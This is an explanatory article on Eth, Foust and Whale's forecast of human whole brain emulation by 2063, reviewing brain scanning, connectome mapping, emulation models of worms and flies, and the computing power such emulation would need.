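# Eth, Foust and Whale's 2013 forecast of whole brain emulation by 2063

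## What the paper predicted and how it reasoned

Whole brain emulation (WBE), also called uploading, is a proposed technology in which a computer runs a model of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. Nobody has emulated a human brain. In *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century*, Eth, Foust and Whale (2014) asked whether anyone would do so by 2063, fifty years after they wrote. They named four technologies that WBE would need, chose the two factors they found most uncertain, and derived four possible futures. In the one they thought most likely, WBE exists and people use it for "moderately cooperative ends".

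### Emulation, simulation and trained AI

When Eth, Foust and Whale wrote, the main technical study of whole brain emulation was Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a roadmap that grew out of a workshop at Oxford in May 2007. The basic method is to scan one brain's structure in detail, build a software model from the scan and run it. The attempt succeeds if the model behaves in essentially the same way as the original brain.

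Sandberg and Bostrom separate this from simulation. A simulation has some of the properties of the thing it models, while an emulation has all the relevant ones, including the internal steps by which one state causes the next. They also put the difference formally. Let a system have a state x(t), receive an input I and produce an output O(t), so that

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t)).

A second system, with its own rule F, simulates the first if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first only if F is the same as the first system's rule f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. A program that found the right outputs in a lookup table would simulate the first system without emulating it.

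Strictly speaking, a brain emulation probably can't pass even the weaker test. A circuit of three neurons can be chaotic, so tiny differences in its starting state grow until the outputs diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore accept a model whose errors are smaller than the noise already present in the brain. Such a model would act in a way the person might have acted, though perhaps not exactly as they would have that day.

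Developers make AI trained on data without copying a brain. They adjust the numbers inside an artificial network until its outputs fit a large body of text or other examples. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) later distinguished three routes to artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI at least as capable as people at most or all intellectual tasks): AI built from the ground up, AI that borrows loosely from the principles of the brain, and WBE. Under the definition in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), a biologically faithful emulation needs a wiring diagram of all the neurons and a high-resolution model of their electrical behaviour, along with the various cell types and chemical signals. Because these requirements are so different from those of training a network, a better chatbot is not evidence that WBE is nearer, except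 to the extent that AI speeds up neuroscience. Sandberg and Bostrom thought AI could greatly speed up neuroscience, and that it might also remove some of the reasons for wanting WBE.

### The 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom divided the work into scanning, translation and simulation. Scanning means imaging an entire brain finely enough to show the parts that matter. Translation, or scan interpretation, turns the images into a model that can be run. Software traces each cell, finds the synapses (the junctions where neurons signal to one another), sorts the cells by type and estimates the properties of each. Simulation means running the model with a virtual body and surroundings. Sandberg and Bostrom expected the scan to be destructive, with machines slicing a preserved brain and imaging the pieces, because this had already been done on a small scale. Robert Freitas, one of the workshop's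 participants, had pointed out that devices inside a living brain might take the measurements instead, and they did not rule this out.

In the first phase of the plan, researchers develop the methods on small samples and find out what an emulation requires. The next phase begins once an automated pipeline can turn tissue into a working model. The remaining problem is mostly size, and researchers move from *C. elegans*, a roundworm with 302 neurons, through insects or snails to mice, larger mammals and people. They could test the emulations along the way, for instance by training a snail before scanning it and checking whether the emulation remembers its training.

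Much of the plan's appeal comes from the hypothesis that nobody has to understand the brain as a whole to emulate it. If the builders have a full inventory of the brain's parts and rules for how each part changes from moment to moment, the behaviour should emerge even if they can't explain it. Sandberg and Bostrom accepted that the builders would need some understanding, at least enough to know which data to collect.

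The open question was which parts belong in the inventory. They listed eleven possible levels of detail, from high-level mental modules down to quantum interactions. WBE can work only if there is some level, between the atom and the whole brain, below which finer detail stops mattering, a property they called scale separation. Computers have this property, since one can emulate a chip by tracking its bits and ignoring the currents that carry them. In a turbulent fluid, however, predicting the large movements requires modeling the small ones too. They wrote that WBE would be infeasible if the brain resembled the fluid in this respect.

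In an informal poll at the workshop, participants generally favoured levels 4 to 6. Level 4 is a network of neurons that fire in spikes, level 5 adds ion channels and voltages within each cell, and level 6 adds chemical concentrations. Two participants thought that coarser models might be enough, while two others suspected that the first emulations would need some detail at the scale of protein complexes. The roadmap's best-known conclusion, that human emulations "should be possible before mid-century", holds only if level 5 is enough.

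### Where the paper came from

The 2013 paper appeared in *Brain Emulation and Connectomics* (2013), a special issue of the Journal of Artificial General Intelligence edited by Randal Koene and Diana Deca. Connectomics is the mapping of neurons and the connections between them, and the map itself is called a connectome. Koene had taken part in the 2007 workshop, and Muehlhauser (2014) interviewed him about the prospects for WBE in *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation*. The issue also includes an article on the legal personhood of emulated people and one by Peter Eckersley and Anders Sandberg on whether brain emulation is dangerous.

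Eth, Foust and Whale submitted their paper on 31 July 2013, and the journal accepted it on 31 December. The issue is dated December 2013 but went online on 25 April 2014, so some writers cite the paper as 2013 and others as 2014. The paper's fifty-year forecast period starts in 2013.

That same July, Eth also co-wrote *On the Technology Prospects and Investment Opportunities for Scalable Neuroscience* (Dean, Ahanonu and colleagues, 2013), a survey of instruments for measuring the brain that Thomas Dean of Google and a group of students produced in a class at Stanford. It looked only ten years ahead. According to its summary, nanoscale recording devices fall in the slowest category, at five to ten years, and safely getting data out of billions of them would probably require fundamental advances.

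Eth's own appendix, which is not part of the WBE paper, is bolder. In one scheme, neurons record their activity in DNA, and small packets carry the DNA to about 1,000 chips inside the brain that sequence it. Eth assumed that sequencing speed would keep doubling every 0.8 years. If so, the chips could deliver a trillion bits a second after ten years, or about ten bits per neuron per second, and could read out all 100 billion neurons at one-millisecond resolution after about fifteen. Eth calculated only the reading speed, and assumed that someone would find a way to make neurons record their activity in DNA. The calculation still shows how fast Eth thought the measurement of living brains might advance.

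### The argument

Eth and colleagues start from the claim by proponents of whole brain emulation (WBE) that it will arrive in the next few decades. The abstract doesn't name any proponents, but in 2013 the futurist Ray Kurzweil was predicting WBE by 2045 (Sconce, *The Ghostularity*, 2015). The paper then lists four requirements for WBE: a scan of the brain, a way to turn that scan into a model, a computer able to run the model, and a simulated body and environment.

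This list is close to the roadmap's, but it puts the body and its surroundings under a separate heading. Including them makes sense because an emulation without a body might soon stop behaving like its original. Sandberg and Bostrom noted that people deprived of sensation or movement seem to develop intellectual and perceptual problems within days.

WBE requires all four technologies, so the failure of any one would prevent it. Suppose, for illustration, that each had an independent 80% chance of being ready by 2063. The chance of having all four would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. Assuming independence is probably too pessimistic. Sandberg and Bostrom argued that these technologies develop in clusters, since better microscopes make better image software worth writing, and vice versa. They added that the same links let a slow field hold back related ones. Alstott (2014), in *Will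 We Hit a Wall?*, from the same special issue, argues that most forecasts of WBE consider only a fraction of the technologies it depends on, and that the neglected ones may contain the bottleneck. A forecast based on four broad headings could easily miss such a bottleneck.

Among the technical factors, Eth and colleagues single out "advanced miniscule probes that can amass neural data in vivo", that is, in a living brain. Eth later called them nanoscale neural probes and, in an online discussion of *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, described them as nanoparticles or nanorobots that scan the brain from the inside. This differs from the roadmap's approach, which uses slices of preserved tissue. Eth later explained that much of the brain's information processing happens at a scale smaller than the cell, and that researchers would probably need probes to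 find out how it works. Studying how the brain works is a different task from scanning the person to be copied, and it is unclear from the abstract which one Eth and colleagues had in mind.

Singling out the probes implies that the rest of the technical list is less uncertain. Sandberg and Bostrom would have agreed about computing, since commercial demand was going to drive it regardless of brain research. But they placed scan interpretation, the automatic identification of cell types, synapses and their properties, among the areas with few researchers and weak outside demand, which they thought were the hardest to forecast. By their reasoning, it should have been listed with the probes as a leading uncertainty.

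The other factor Eth and colleagues stress is whether the culture surrounding WBE becomes cooperative or competitive. The roadmap does not cover this factor because the 2007 workshop deliberately set socioeconomic questions aside.

Eth, Foust and Whale derive four scenarios from the two factors. Two outcomes for each factor would give four combinations, and crossing two uncertainties this way is common in scenario planning. The abstract describes only the favoured scenario, in which WBE is realised and its uses are moderately cooperative. The word "moderately" suggests that they saw the social factor as a matter of degree.

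The two factors are probably not independent. Sandberg and Bostrom argued that the effect of WBE on society would depend on which capability matured last. If computing came last, people would have years of warning as ever more complex animals were emulated. If scanning resolution or interpretation came last, the computers would already be available, and human emulation could follow soon after that of the first simple organisms. A late breakthrough in probes would fit the second case, bringing WBE about but leaving little time to build the cooperation that the favoured scenario includes.

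### What kind of forecast this is

The abstract ranks four scenarios without giving their probabilities. If the four cover every possibility, the "most likely" one could have a probability only slightly above 25%. The chance of WBE itself could be higher, because a competitive scenario might also include it. A reader could accept the ranking whether they put the chance of WBE by 2063 at 40% or 90%.

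Other forecasters have made more specific forecasts. The roadmap calculates the earliest year in which a given sum of money would buy enough computing power for each level of detail. Sandberg (2014) later built a Monte Carlo model, which draws uncertain inputs at random many times to produce a spread of dates. A scenario exercise is better suited to identifying which developments to watch than to predicting a date.

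*Whole brain emulation*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, cites the paper to support the view that people will probably be able to emulate brains this century, unless other forms of AI come first. The end of the century is almost four decades later than the paper's date of 2063, and the paper's abstract does not include the condition about AI.

### What would count as success

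The abstract defines whole brain emulation as modelling an entire human brain with "thoughts, feelings, memories, and skills intact". The roadmap's scale of success can make this definition more precise.

| Level | What it takes |
|---|---|
| 1a. Parts list | An inventory of the brain's components at a given size, with their properties and interactions |
| 1b. Complete scan | A high-resolution 3D scan of a whole brain |
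| 2. Brain database | The scan and the parts list combined |
| 3. Functional emulation | Basic activity typical of the species, such as a sleeping or waking state |
| 4. Species-generic emulation | The full range of human behaviour and learning, but no particular person's |
| 5. Individual emulation | Activity closer to the original brain's than to any other's, with most memories and skills kept |
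| 6a. Person emulation | The ability to fill a particular social role, such as a job |
| 6b. Mind emulation | Subjective experience of the kind the original brain would have had |
| 6c. Personal identity emulation | A true continuation of the original person |

The paper's definition includes memories and skills, which points to level 5. A level 4 emulation would not meet the definition, because it would not have a particular person's memories. Level 5 also covers "feelings" if the word refers to behaviour, but if it refers to experience, the standard is 6b. Sandberg and Bostrom left all three versions of level 6 out of their analysis because they considered them poorly understood and hard to test. The fairest reading of the forecast is that at least one human brain will be emulated at level 5 by the end of 2063.

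Even so, people could still disagree about whether the forecast had come true. The abstract sets no threshold for "intact" and no requirement for speed or cost, so an emulation that needed a year of computing for a minute of thought would satisfy the wording. A single laboratory demonstration might also qualify, although people use the technology in the favoured scenario, which suggests something more widespread. How close a copy has to be was still unresolved in 2025, when Linssen and Koene's *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* proposed using tests of function to decide which kinds of accuracy to give up. The social half of the forecast is even vaguer, because the abstract gives observers in 2063 no measure for telling a moderately cooperative use of WBE from a competitive one.

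## Scanning the brain: living probes or preserved tissue

Eth, Foust and Whale did not explain in their abstract why probes worried them more than any other technology. Eth set out the reasoning four years later in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, which cites the 2013 paper for the claim that WBE is unlikely without nanoscale neural probes. The forecast therefore depends on an instrument that nobody has built, unless the claim is wrong and a preserved brain and a very large number of microscopes might be enough.

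### The argument for probes

Eth starts the argument with findings that overturned scientists' earlier picture of the brain as a set of nodes that pass spikes across passive synapses. Neurons compute within their cell bodies, their axons (the fibres that send signals) and their dendrites (the branches that receive them). They use about 10 common neurotransmitters and 200 less common neuromodulators, chemicals that adjust how cells respond to other signals. They can also influence one another without a synapse, through local electric fields or chemicals that drift between cells. Synapses come in many types and process information themselves. Most of these findings surprised the people who made them, and Eth expects more surprises.

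Eth then argues that researchers will have to study these processes in a living brain, because biological systems can behave quite differently in a dish. No instrument available in 2017 could do this on a large scale. An electron microscope can resolve the inside of a synapse, but only in dead tissue, so it can't show activity. MRI works on living people, but its resolution is too coarse, and the skull may limit how much it can improve. A patch clamp, a fine glass pipette sealed onto a cell, measures a few signals in one neuron or a small group. Eth concludes that nanoscale probes are "the only foreseeable technology" for the job.

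Eth's figure of ten glia for every neuron looks wrong. Glia are the brain cells that do not communicate by electrical impulses. In *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution*, Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues found a ratio of two to one in a cubic millimetre of human temporal cortex. Google Research's *Ten years of neuroscience at Google yields maps of human brain* gives the counts as about 32,000 glia and 16,000 neurons. This is a single sample from one region, and the ratio may differ elsewhere. Eth's argument depends on glia affecting how neurons signal, not on their number, and neuroscientists still don't know whether an emulation has to include them.

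Eth reasons that because subcellular processing happens at the nanoscale, studying it will probably take nanotechnology. This inference is weaker, because biologists can already engineer neurons to make a fluorescent protein that glows when the cell is active, and watch the glow through a microscope. The sensor is a molecule inside the cell, but the equipment that reads it stays outside. Researchers have made similar sensors for some neurotransmitters, although these cover only a small fraction of the brain's chemical signals. The harder problem is getting readings from deep tissue, which a microscope can't image.

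### General rules and individual brains

Sandberg and Bostrom's plan to slice and image a preserved brain needs no nanotechnology. As Eth summarises it, researchers would use laboratory experiments, including some on neurons in a dish, to model how the cells behave. They would use the models to choose the next experiments, and repeat the process until the models were good enough. Eth was "very doubtful" that the method would yield enough detail, because so much of the processing is subcellular and results from cells in a dish may be misleading.

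Even if Eth is right on both points, it might still be possible to copy a brain without putting probes throughout it. By experimenting on samples of living tissue, mostly in animals, researchers can learn general rules, such as how a certain type of synapse responds to a signal and how it changes with use. They would then need to learn from the person's own brain only which neurons connect, and the type and strength of each connection. Similarly, an engineer who knows how each kind of component behaves can work out what a circuit board does without turning it on.

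This route assumes that the rules hold for cells and people outside the sample, and that preserved tissue keeps a visible trace of everything that differs between individuals. Nobody has established either assumption. If two synapses look identical in preserved tissue but behaved differently in life, someone would have to measure them before the person died, and Eth's conclusion would stand.

The strategy in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* relies on both assumptions. Researchers would first measure activity, wiring and molecules in the same small animals, learn how structure predicts function, and then apply what they learned to mammalian brains that they can map but can't fully record. The report describes inferring function directly from structure as an unsolved problem. The project's leader, Schons, calls the approach speculative and "surprisingly underexplored" in the 2026 essay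 *Building Brains on a Computer*.

One project is producing the kind of data that could test it. Researchers at Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded 70,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish while it performed tasks, then scanned the same animal's brain with an electron microscope. The work has cost more than $10 million since 2019, and proofreaders were still correcting the map when Schons wrote.

### Recording living brains

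In a 2013 survey of instruments that Eth co-wrote, Dean and colleagues expected nanoscale recorders between 2018 and 2023. They thought manufacturers would be able to make a chip with about 10,000 transistors, under 10 micrometres across and roughly the size of a cell, within about five years. The chip would have to use less than 10 nanowatts, or its waste heat could damage the cell. Most semiconductors are toxic to cells, so engineers would have to find safer materials or better ways to seal off the toxic ones. Existing radio and optical links also do not scale to billions of devices.

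The power limit is much harder to meet for a whole brain than for one cell. If each of a person's 86 billion neurons had its own 10-nanowatt chip, the chips would use 860 watts, while the brain itself runs on about 20. A million chips would use a hundredth of a watt, so heat is another reason to put chips in only a sample of neurons.

The predicted dates have passed, and cell-sized recorders are still not standard tools. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* has sections on scalp electrodes, functional MRI, implanted electrodes, ultrasound and optical methods, but none on nanoscale probes. The implants neuroscientists use are far larger than a cell. The most common, Neuropixels, is a needle with hundreds or thousands of recording sites, and the company Neuralink uses 64 threads. According to Schons, implanted arrays usually record up to about 1,000 neurons, and each thread damages the tissue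 it passes through.

Microscopes have made the larger gains. In 2008 researchers using fluorescent calcium sensors could follow a few thousand neurons at once, and by 2025 they could follow about a million in a mouse's cortex, or 1.4% of the mouse's 70 million neurons. The method takes only around 20 measurements per second, so it misses individual spikes in many types of neuron. Schons assumes a full recording would need 200 per second from every neuron.

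| | Measurements per second | Multiple of the current record |
|---|---|---|
| Largest mouse recording | 20 million | 1 |
| Whole mouse brain | 14 billion | 700 |
| Whole human brain | 17.2 trillion | 860,000 |

Nobody has recorded even 90% of an animal's neurons at once. The best results are about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half the neurons in *C. elegans*. When the worm crawls, its head swings nearly twice its own width every second, and researchers can track fewer than a third of its neurons. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* predicts that physical limits will keep recording every neuron in a mammal's brain extremely challenging for the foreseeable future.

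Eth, Foust and Whale were right to treat the probes as uncertain. Since 2013, the progress most relevant to copying a brain has come from dead tissue, which researchers can slice, stain and image for as long as they like.

### Mapping preserved tissue

In 2013, *C. elegans* was the only animal with a complete connectome. Researchers have made nearly all the later maps by slicing preserved tissue and imaging it with electron microscopes, as the roadmap proposed. The software that traces the neurons can split one neuron into pieces or merge two into one, and human proofreaders correct these errors.

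Fruit flies were the first animals with complex behaviour to have their whole brains mapped. The finished map of a female's brain has 139,255 neurons, according to *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila*, and about 130 million synapses, according to *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*. In September 2026 a consortium published a map of a male's entire central nervous system, including the nerve cord. MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) describes it as the largest whole-brain connectome to date. Making it took 13 months on seven microscopes and about 44 person-years of proofreading, according to *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about half an hour of proofreading per neuron.

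Half an hour is a large improvement. *Connectomics and the neural basis of behaviour* estimated that better automation had already cut the work of proofreading a fly's central brain, which has about 40,000 neurons, from around 2,000 person-years to about 30. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* describes how another team has since mapped a second brain and nerve cord with help from paid proofreaders and citizen scientists.

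Maps of mammalian brains cover only fragments. The largest from a mouse covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, where researchers also recorded the neurons' activity before slicing the tissue. Proofreaders had made 1,046,656 edits to it by September 2024, according to *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, but some cells are much more complete than others. Surgeons removed the human sample from a 45-year-old woman to reach the source of her epilepsy. Shapson-Coe and colleagues cut it into 5,019 sections and collected 1.4 petabytes of images. They fully proofread 104 neurons, which needed an average of about 760 corrections each in the version of the map they adopted.

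| Tissue | Volume | Neurons | Proofreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female fly brain (2024) | 0.0175 mm³, counting only the regions dense with synapses | 139,255 | Finished |
| Male fly brain and nerve cord (2026) | 0.082 mm³ | 166,691 | Finished |
| Mouse visual cortex (2025) | About 1 mm³ | About 120,000 | Partial |
| Human temporal cortex (2024) | 1.05 mm³ | About 16,000 | 104 neurons |

The human sample is about 0.00007% of a brain.

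Even finished brain maps have gaps. *Connectome quality converges predictably to reveal optimal stopping points during proofreading* (Martinez, Matelsky and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 44.7% of synapses in the female fly map join two fully proofread cells, and that further proofreading would mostly strengthen known pathways rather than reveal new ones. Such a map may be good enough for studying flies in general, but an emulation of an individual could depend on the exact strength of those pathways. Software also missed about 19% of synapses in the male fly, and 11% of excitatory and 35% of inhibitory synapses in the human sample.

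The main mouse result of 2026 is a map of the retina. Within 12 months, the *Eyewire II* team proofread more than 25,000 of an estimated 100,000 cells in three major classes. The median time per cell ranged from 2 to 41 minutes, depending on the type. Retinal cells are easier to proofread than many neurons elsewhere in the brain, which have much longer branches. Other groups are aiming to map 10 cubic millimetres, or 2–3% of a mouse brain. A programme at the US National Institutes of Health plans to have the infrastructure for a complete mouse connectome by 2033.

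Three newer methods could make larger maps practical. The first, expansion microscopy, dates from 2015. Researchers soak the tissue in a polymer that swells and enlarges it up to about twenty times, so an ordinary light microscope can resolve synapses. They can also stain the expanded tissue to show which proteins each synapse contains. This weakens Eth's objection to destructive scanning, because preserved tissue can then reveal some of the chemistry as well as the shape, though it still can't show chemical processes as they happen.

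The non-profit E11 Bio developed the second method, protein barcodes. Each neuron makes its own combination of proteins, which antibodies stain in a distinctive colour, so software can match two distant pieces of the same cell. The third method is PATHFINDER, an AI system that Google released in 2025. It learned what real neurons look like from thousands of human-checked examples, and it rejects implausible connections that a person would otherwise have to review. Schons says it cuts human proofreading by a factor of about 80.

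### The cost of a human map

Proofreading accounts for most of the cost of a connectome. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million to image and another $7–21 billion to proofread. The project would take up to 17 years, including about five years of imaging with 20 electron microscopes.

For a human brain the labour is far beyond any possible workforce. Suppose that each neuron takes 3.5 hours to proofread. Then

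86 billion neurons × 3.5 hours ≈ 300 billion hours,

which is a year's full-time work for 150 million people. The assumption may even be generous, since Schons puts a mouse neuron at 40 hours or more. If PATHFINDER's 80-fold saving carried over to human tissue, 3.5 hours would become less than three minutes, and the total would fall to about 4 billion hours. Starting from 40 hours per neuron, it would be about 43 billion. Software will have to do nearly all of the checking before anyone can map a human brain.

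The same calculation can be done in dollars. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of the longer report, uses $100 billion as the budget for a human connectome. Divided among 86 billion neurons, that is about $1.16 per neuron for everything from slicing to proofreading. The first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money. Recent work on small animals costs about $100 per neuron, which is still 86 times the target. For rodents, proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron, roughly 860 times the target. At $100 to $1,000 per neuron, a human map would cost between $8.6 trillion and $86 trillion.

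The summary's chart projects a cost of about $1 per neuron by 2030, which would fit the budget. The long-run trend is much slower. The cost fell from $16,500 in 1986 to $100 in 2025, halving about every five years. At that rate, the small-animal figure would reach $1.16 around 2059, four years before the forecast's 2063 deadline, and the rodent figure would take until the 2070s. This extrapolation is crude. Automated proofreading could cut the cost suddenly, but human neurons should cost more than mouse neurons because each one comes with several times as much tissue to image. The human sample contained about 16,000 neurons, while a similar volume of mouse cortex contained 120,000.

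Schons reaches $100 billion by a different calculation. If software takes over nearly all the proofreading, a first mouse connectome might cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, and a first human one about 1,000 times more. Later human maps would cost tens of billions each, because the microscopes would already exist. The factor of 1,000 roughly matches the ratio of neuron counts, but imaging costs depend mainly on volume, and a human brain has about 3,000 times the volume of a mouse's. By the Wellcome Trust's figures, imaging a mouse brain takes 100 microscope-years, so a human brain would take about 300,000. Finishing in five years would require 60,000 electron microscopes, which is why much of the hope for a human map depends on expansion microscopy and its cheaper instruments. The images would also fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, more than a million times the size of the human cortex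 data set, though compression might reduce this by a factor of up to 128.

Viren Jain, who co-led the human cortex project at Google, told Scientific American in 2024 that a map of an entire human brain was unlikely in the next few decades (*A Cubic Millimeter of a Human Brain Has Been Mapped*). He said this a year before Google released PATHFINDER. Even if the map took three decades, it would be finished in 2054, leaving nine years before 2063 to turn it into a working emulation.

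## Building the model, running it and giving it a body

A finished connectome still has to be translated into a model that a computer can run. An emulation also needs the computer itself and a simulated body. Eth and colleagues did not count any of these among their most uncertain factors. That looks about right for the computer and the body, but translation has proved much harder. The clearest evidence comes from a worm whose wiring biologists have had since 1986.

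### What a wiring diagram leaves out

Electron microscope images show where neurons meet and how large each synapse is, but little about which chemicals a synapse uses, which receptors receive them or which ion channels a cell has. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, these details determine how strongly a synapse acts and how easily a neuron fires. Wiring maps often miss gap junctions, the direct electrical links between cells. Still images also can't show the rules by which synapses change with experience, and an emulation without those rules couldn't form new memories.

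The missing details clearly matter in *C. elegans*. Randi and colleagues used light to activate single neurons in the worm's head and watched how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often differed from what would be expected from the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they don't touch. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, which are one family of these chemicals, and as of 2025 no simulation of the worm included them.

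Modellers can infer some missing properties from the images. Holler and colleagues found that the size of a synapse reliably predicts its strength in one area of mouse cortex, and software can predict a fly neuron's neurotransmitter from how its synapses look. Modellers can also borrow measurements from other cells or species, or fit the unknown values by adjusting them until the model's output matches recordings. Fitting can mislead because very different sets of values may produce the same output. To tell these sets apart, researchers have to activate or silence neurons and check whether the model reacts as the animal does.

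Values borrowed from other brains are a particular problem for WBE, because averaging over many brains removes what is distinctive about each one. Schons therefore expects the first human emulations to be generic. They would reach level 4 on the roadmap's scale of success, one level below what the forecast requires.

### Models of worms, fish and flies

OpenWorm, a volunteer project that started in 2011, set out to simulate the whole worm from ion channels to behaviour. Its developers had electrical measurements for only a few types of ion channel, so for the rest they used measurements of related channels in other species. Their virtual worm can crawl, but at last report signals ran only from its nervous system to its body, so it couldn't react to what it touched or smelled.

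BAAIWorm (2024) closed that loop. Zhao and colleagues modelled 136 of the worm's 300 or so neurons in fine detail, with 14 types of ion channel, and checked five of the modelled neurons against electrical recordings from real cells. They then tuned the strengths of the synapses until the network's patterns of activity resembled those in living worms. The simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical much as a real one does, but it has no other behaviours. The match in activity is weak evidence that the synapse strengths are correct, because the team fitted them instead of measuring them.

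The most successful whole-brain model is of the fruit fly. Philip Shiu and colleagues took the connections among more than 127,000 neurons from the map of a female's brain and gave every neuron the same simple rule, known as leaky integrate-and-fire. In its basic form, a neuron's voltage V follows

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R I(t),

where I(t) is the current arriving from other neurons, V_rest is the resting voltage, R is the cell membrane's resistance and τ sets how quickly charge leaks away. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and V resets. The number of synapses between two neurons sets the strength of their connection, and the predicted neurotransmitter determines whether it excites or inhibits. That left one free value, a scale factor shared by every synapse. Shiu's team set it so that strong activity in sugar-sensing neurons drove a motor neuron for the mouthparts to about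 80% of its maximum rate.

The team then used the model to predict which neurons take part in feeding and in grooming the antennae. They checked the predictions by imaging, silencing or activating those neurons in real flies, and 91% of 164 predictions were correct. This is impressive for such a simple model. It has no gap junctions, hormones or learning, and its neurons never fire without input, which leaves most of the brain silent. But feeding and grooming are fairly direct responses to a taste or a touch, so wiring probably explains more of them than it would of courtship or memory.

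Lappalainen and colleagues filled the gaps differently in a model of the fly's motion vision, which covers about 45,000 neurons of 64 types. They fixed the wiring and trained the unknown values until the network could detect movement in film clips. The trained network reproduced responses that biologists had already measured, such as the tuning of some neurons to one direction of motion. The result depended heavily on correct wiring and synapse signs.

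Zebrafish researchers have had plenty of recordings but no finished connectome. Immer and colleagues trained an artificial network on video from the Harvard, Janelia and Google recording. In conditions it had not seen, the network predicted activity better over the next second than over longer stretches, and adding recordings from two other fish did not help. Nothing inside the network corresponds to a fish neuron, so it would be a simulation rather than an emulation even if its predictions were perfect. Vishwanathan and colleagues instead built a model from the wiring of about 3,000 brainstem neurons in one fish. It correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position in 20 other fish, but it covers only about 2% of the brain.

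### Testing fidelity

Each team chose its own test, which makes the results hard to compare. ZAPBench, a shared benchmark from 2025, gives every model 10 seconds of a zebrafish's brain activity and scores its forecast of the next 30. Zador and colleagues have proposed an "embodied Turing test", which a virtual animal passes if nobody can tell its behaviour from a real animal's. A model could do well on ZAPBench just by learning statistical patterns, or on the embodied Turing test just by imitation. Tests that involve silencing or activating neurons are harder to pass in these ways because they examine cause and effect. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* recommends combining all of these.

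Linssen and Koene would also use functional tests to guide the design of an emulation. For the kind of emulation forecast in 2013, these tests would have to cover a specific person's memories and skills, which no benchmark for fish or flies measures.

Functional tests assume that function is what matters. Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, objects that optimism about WBE rests on computationalism, the view that the mind is a kind of computer, and on functionalism, which defines a mental state by what it does and so allows different materials to produce the same state. Mandelbaum finds this reasonable for beliefs, because it would be hard to call a state a belief if perception never caused it and it never affected reasoning or action. The experience of seeing green seems less defined by its role. If experience or personality depends on the brain's chemistry, copying the wiring would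 not be enough.

A computationalist can answer that an emulation can include more than the wiring. The roadmap's levels of detail extend to chemicals and proteins, so if a chemical changes how neurons signal, builders can add it to the model. Mandelbaum grants that nothing rules out WBE in principle if the mind is physical, but warns that each finer level makes it less feasible. The warning is fair, and it makes much of the dispute an empirical question about how much detail an emulation needs.

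Chemistry's effects on signalling don't settle whether an emulation would have experiences. Computationalists often use a thought experiment by the philosopher David Chalmers, in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one by one with chips that send identical signals. The person would act and speak exactly as before. If their experience faded, they would never notice, which Chalmers thought implausible. Someone who believes that experience requires biology can accept that it would fade unnoticed. The dispute matters for the forecast only if the "feelings" in the paper's definition must be consciously experienced.

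### Computing power and memory

The computing power an emulation needs depends mostly on its level of detail. The 2008 roadmap gave these estimates for a human brain running in real time:

| Level of detail | Speed (FLOPS) | Memory (petabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 3. Populations of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 0.05 |
| 4. Spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | 8 |
| 5. Ion channels and voltages within cells | 10²² | 10 |
| 6. Chemical concentrations | 10²⁵ | 1,000 |
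| 7. Proteins | 10²⁶ | 10,000 |
| 8. States of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 100,000 |
| 9. Locations of protein complexes | 10³⁰ | 1,000,000 |

El Capitan, an American supercomputer and one of the fastest in the world, was rated at 1.74 × 10¹⁸ FLOPS in 2024. That is enough for level 4 but about 5,700 times too slow for level 5. Peak hardware speeds have roughly tripled every two years. If the fastest machines kept to that pace, one would reach level 5 around 2040 and level 6 around 2053, both before the forecast falls due. Level 9 would have to wait until the 2070s. Nobody can be sure that the trend will last that long, but Eth and colleagues had good reason to worry less about computing than about probes. (Sufficient computing power is also one of the conditions in Sandberg's model of WBE dates.)

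Level 5 might also need less computing power than the roadmap assumed. The roadmap divided each neuron into about 10,000 compartments, each with its own voltage. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* estimates that a model with five compartments per neuron would need a cluster close in capability to Colossus, the machine xAI built from 100,000 GPUs for training AI. Five compartments may be too few, and the estimate leaves out long-term learning.

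A computer can be fast enough to emulate a brain but have too little memory. El Capitan is fast enough for level 4, but its 5.4 petabytes of memory fall short of the roadmap's requirement of 8. Simulating a mouse brain with simple neurons takes about 10¹⁴ FLOPS, which a single modern GPU can supply, but it also takes 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, and a leading GPU in 2025 had 0.288 terabytes.

Moving the data is even harder. Conventional simulations update every neuron and synapse about 10,000 times per second of brain time. If a computer had to read all 8 petabytes at each step, it would move 80 exabytes a second. Spikes also have to travel between chips, which sit idle while they wait for one another. Hardware trends are making this worse, because in the time processing speed triples, the rate at which chips read memory grows only 1.6-fold and the rate at which they exchange data only 1.4-fold.

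One remedy is to update a synapse only when a spike reaches it. Neurons in the human cortex typically fire between 0.5 and 4 times a second, so this could avoid most updates. Engineers have built chips to do this, and Intel's Hala Point system (2024) can simulate up to 1.15 billion simple neurons. This method helps less when many neurons fire at once, and detailed neuron models need continuous updates even when no spikes arrive.

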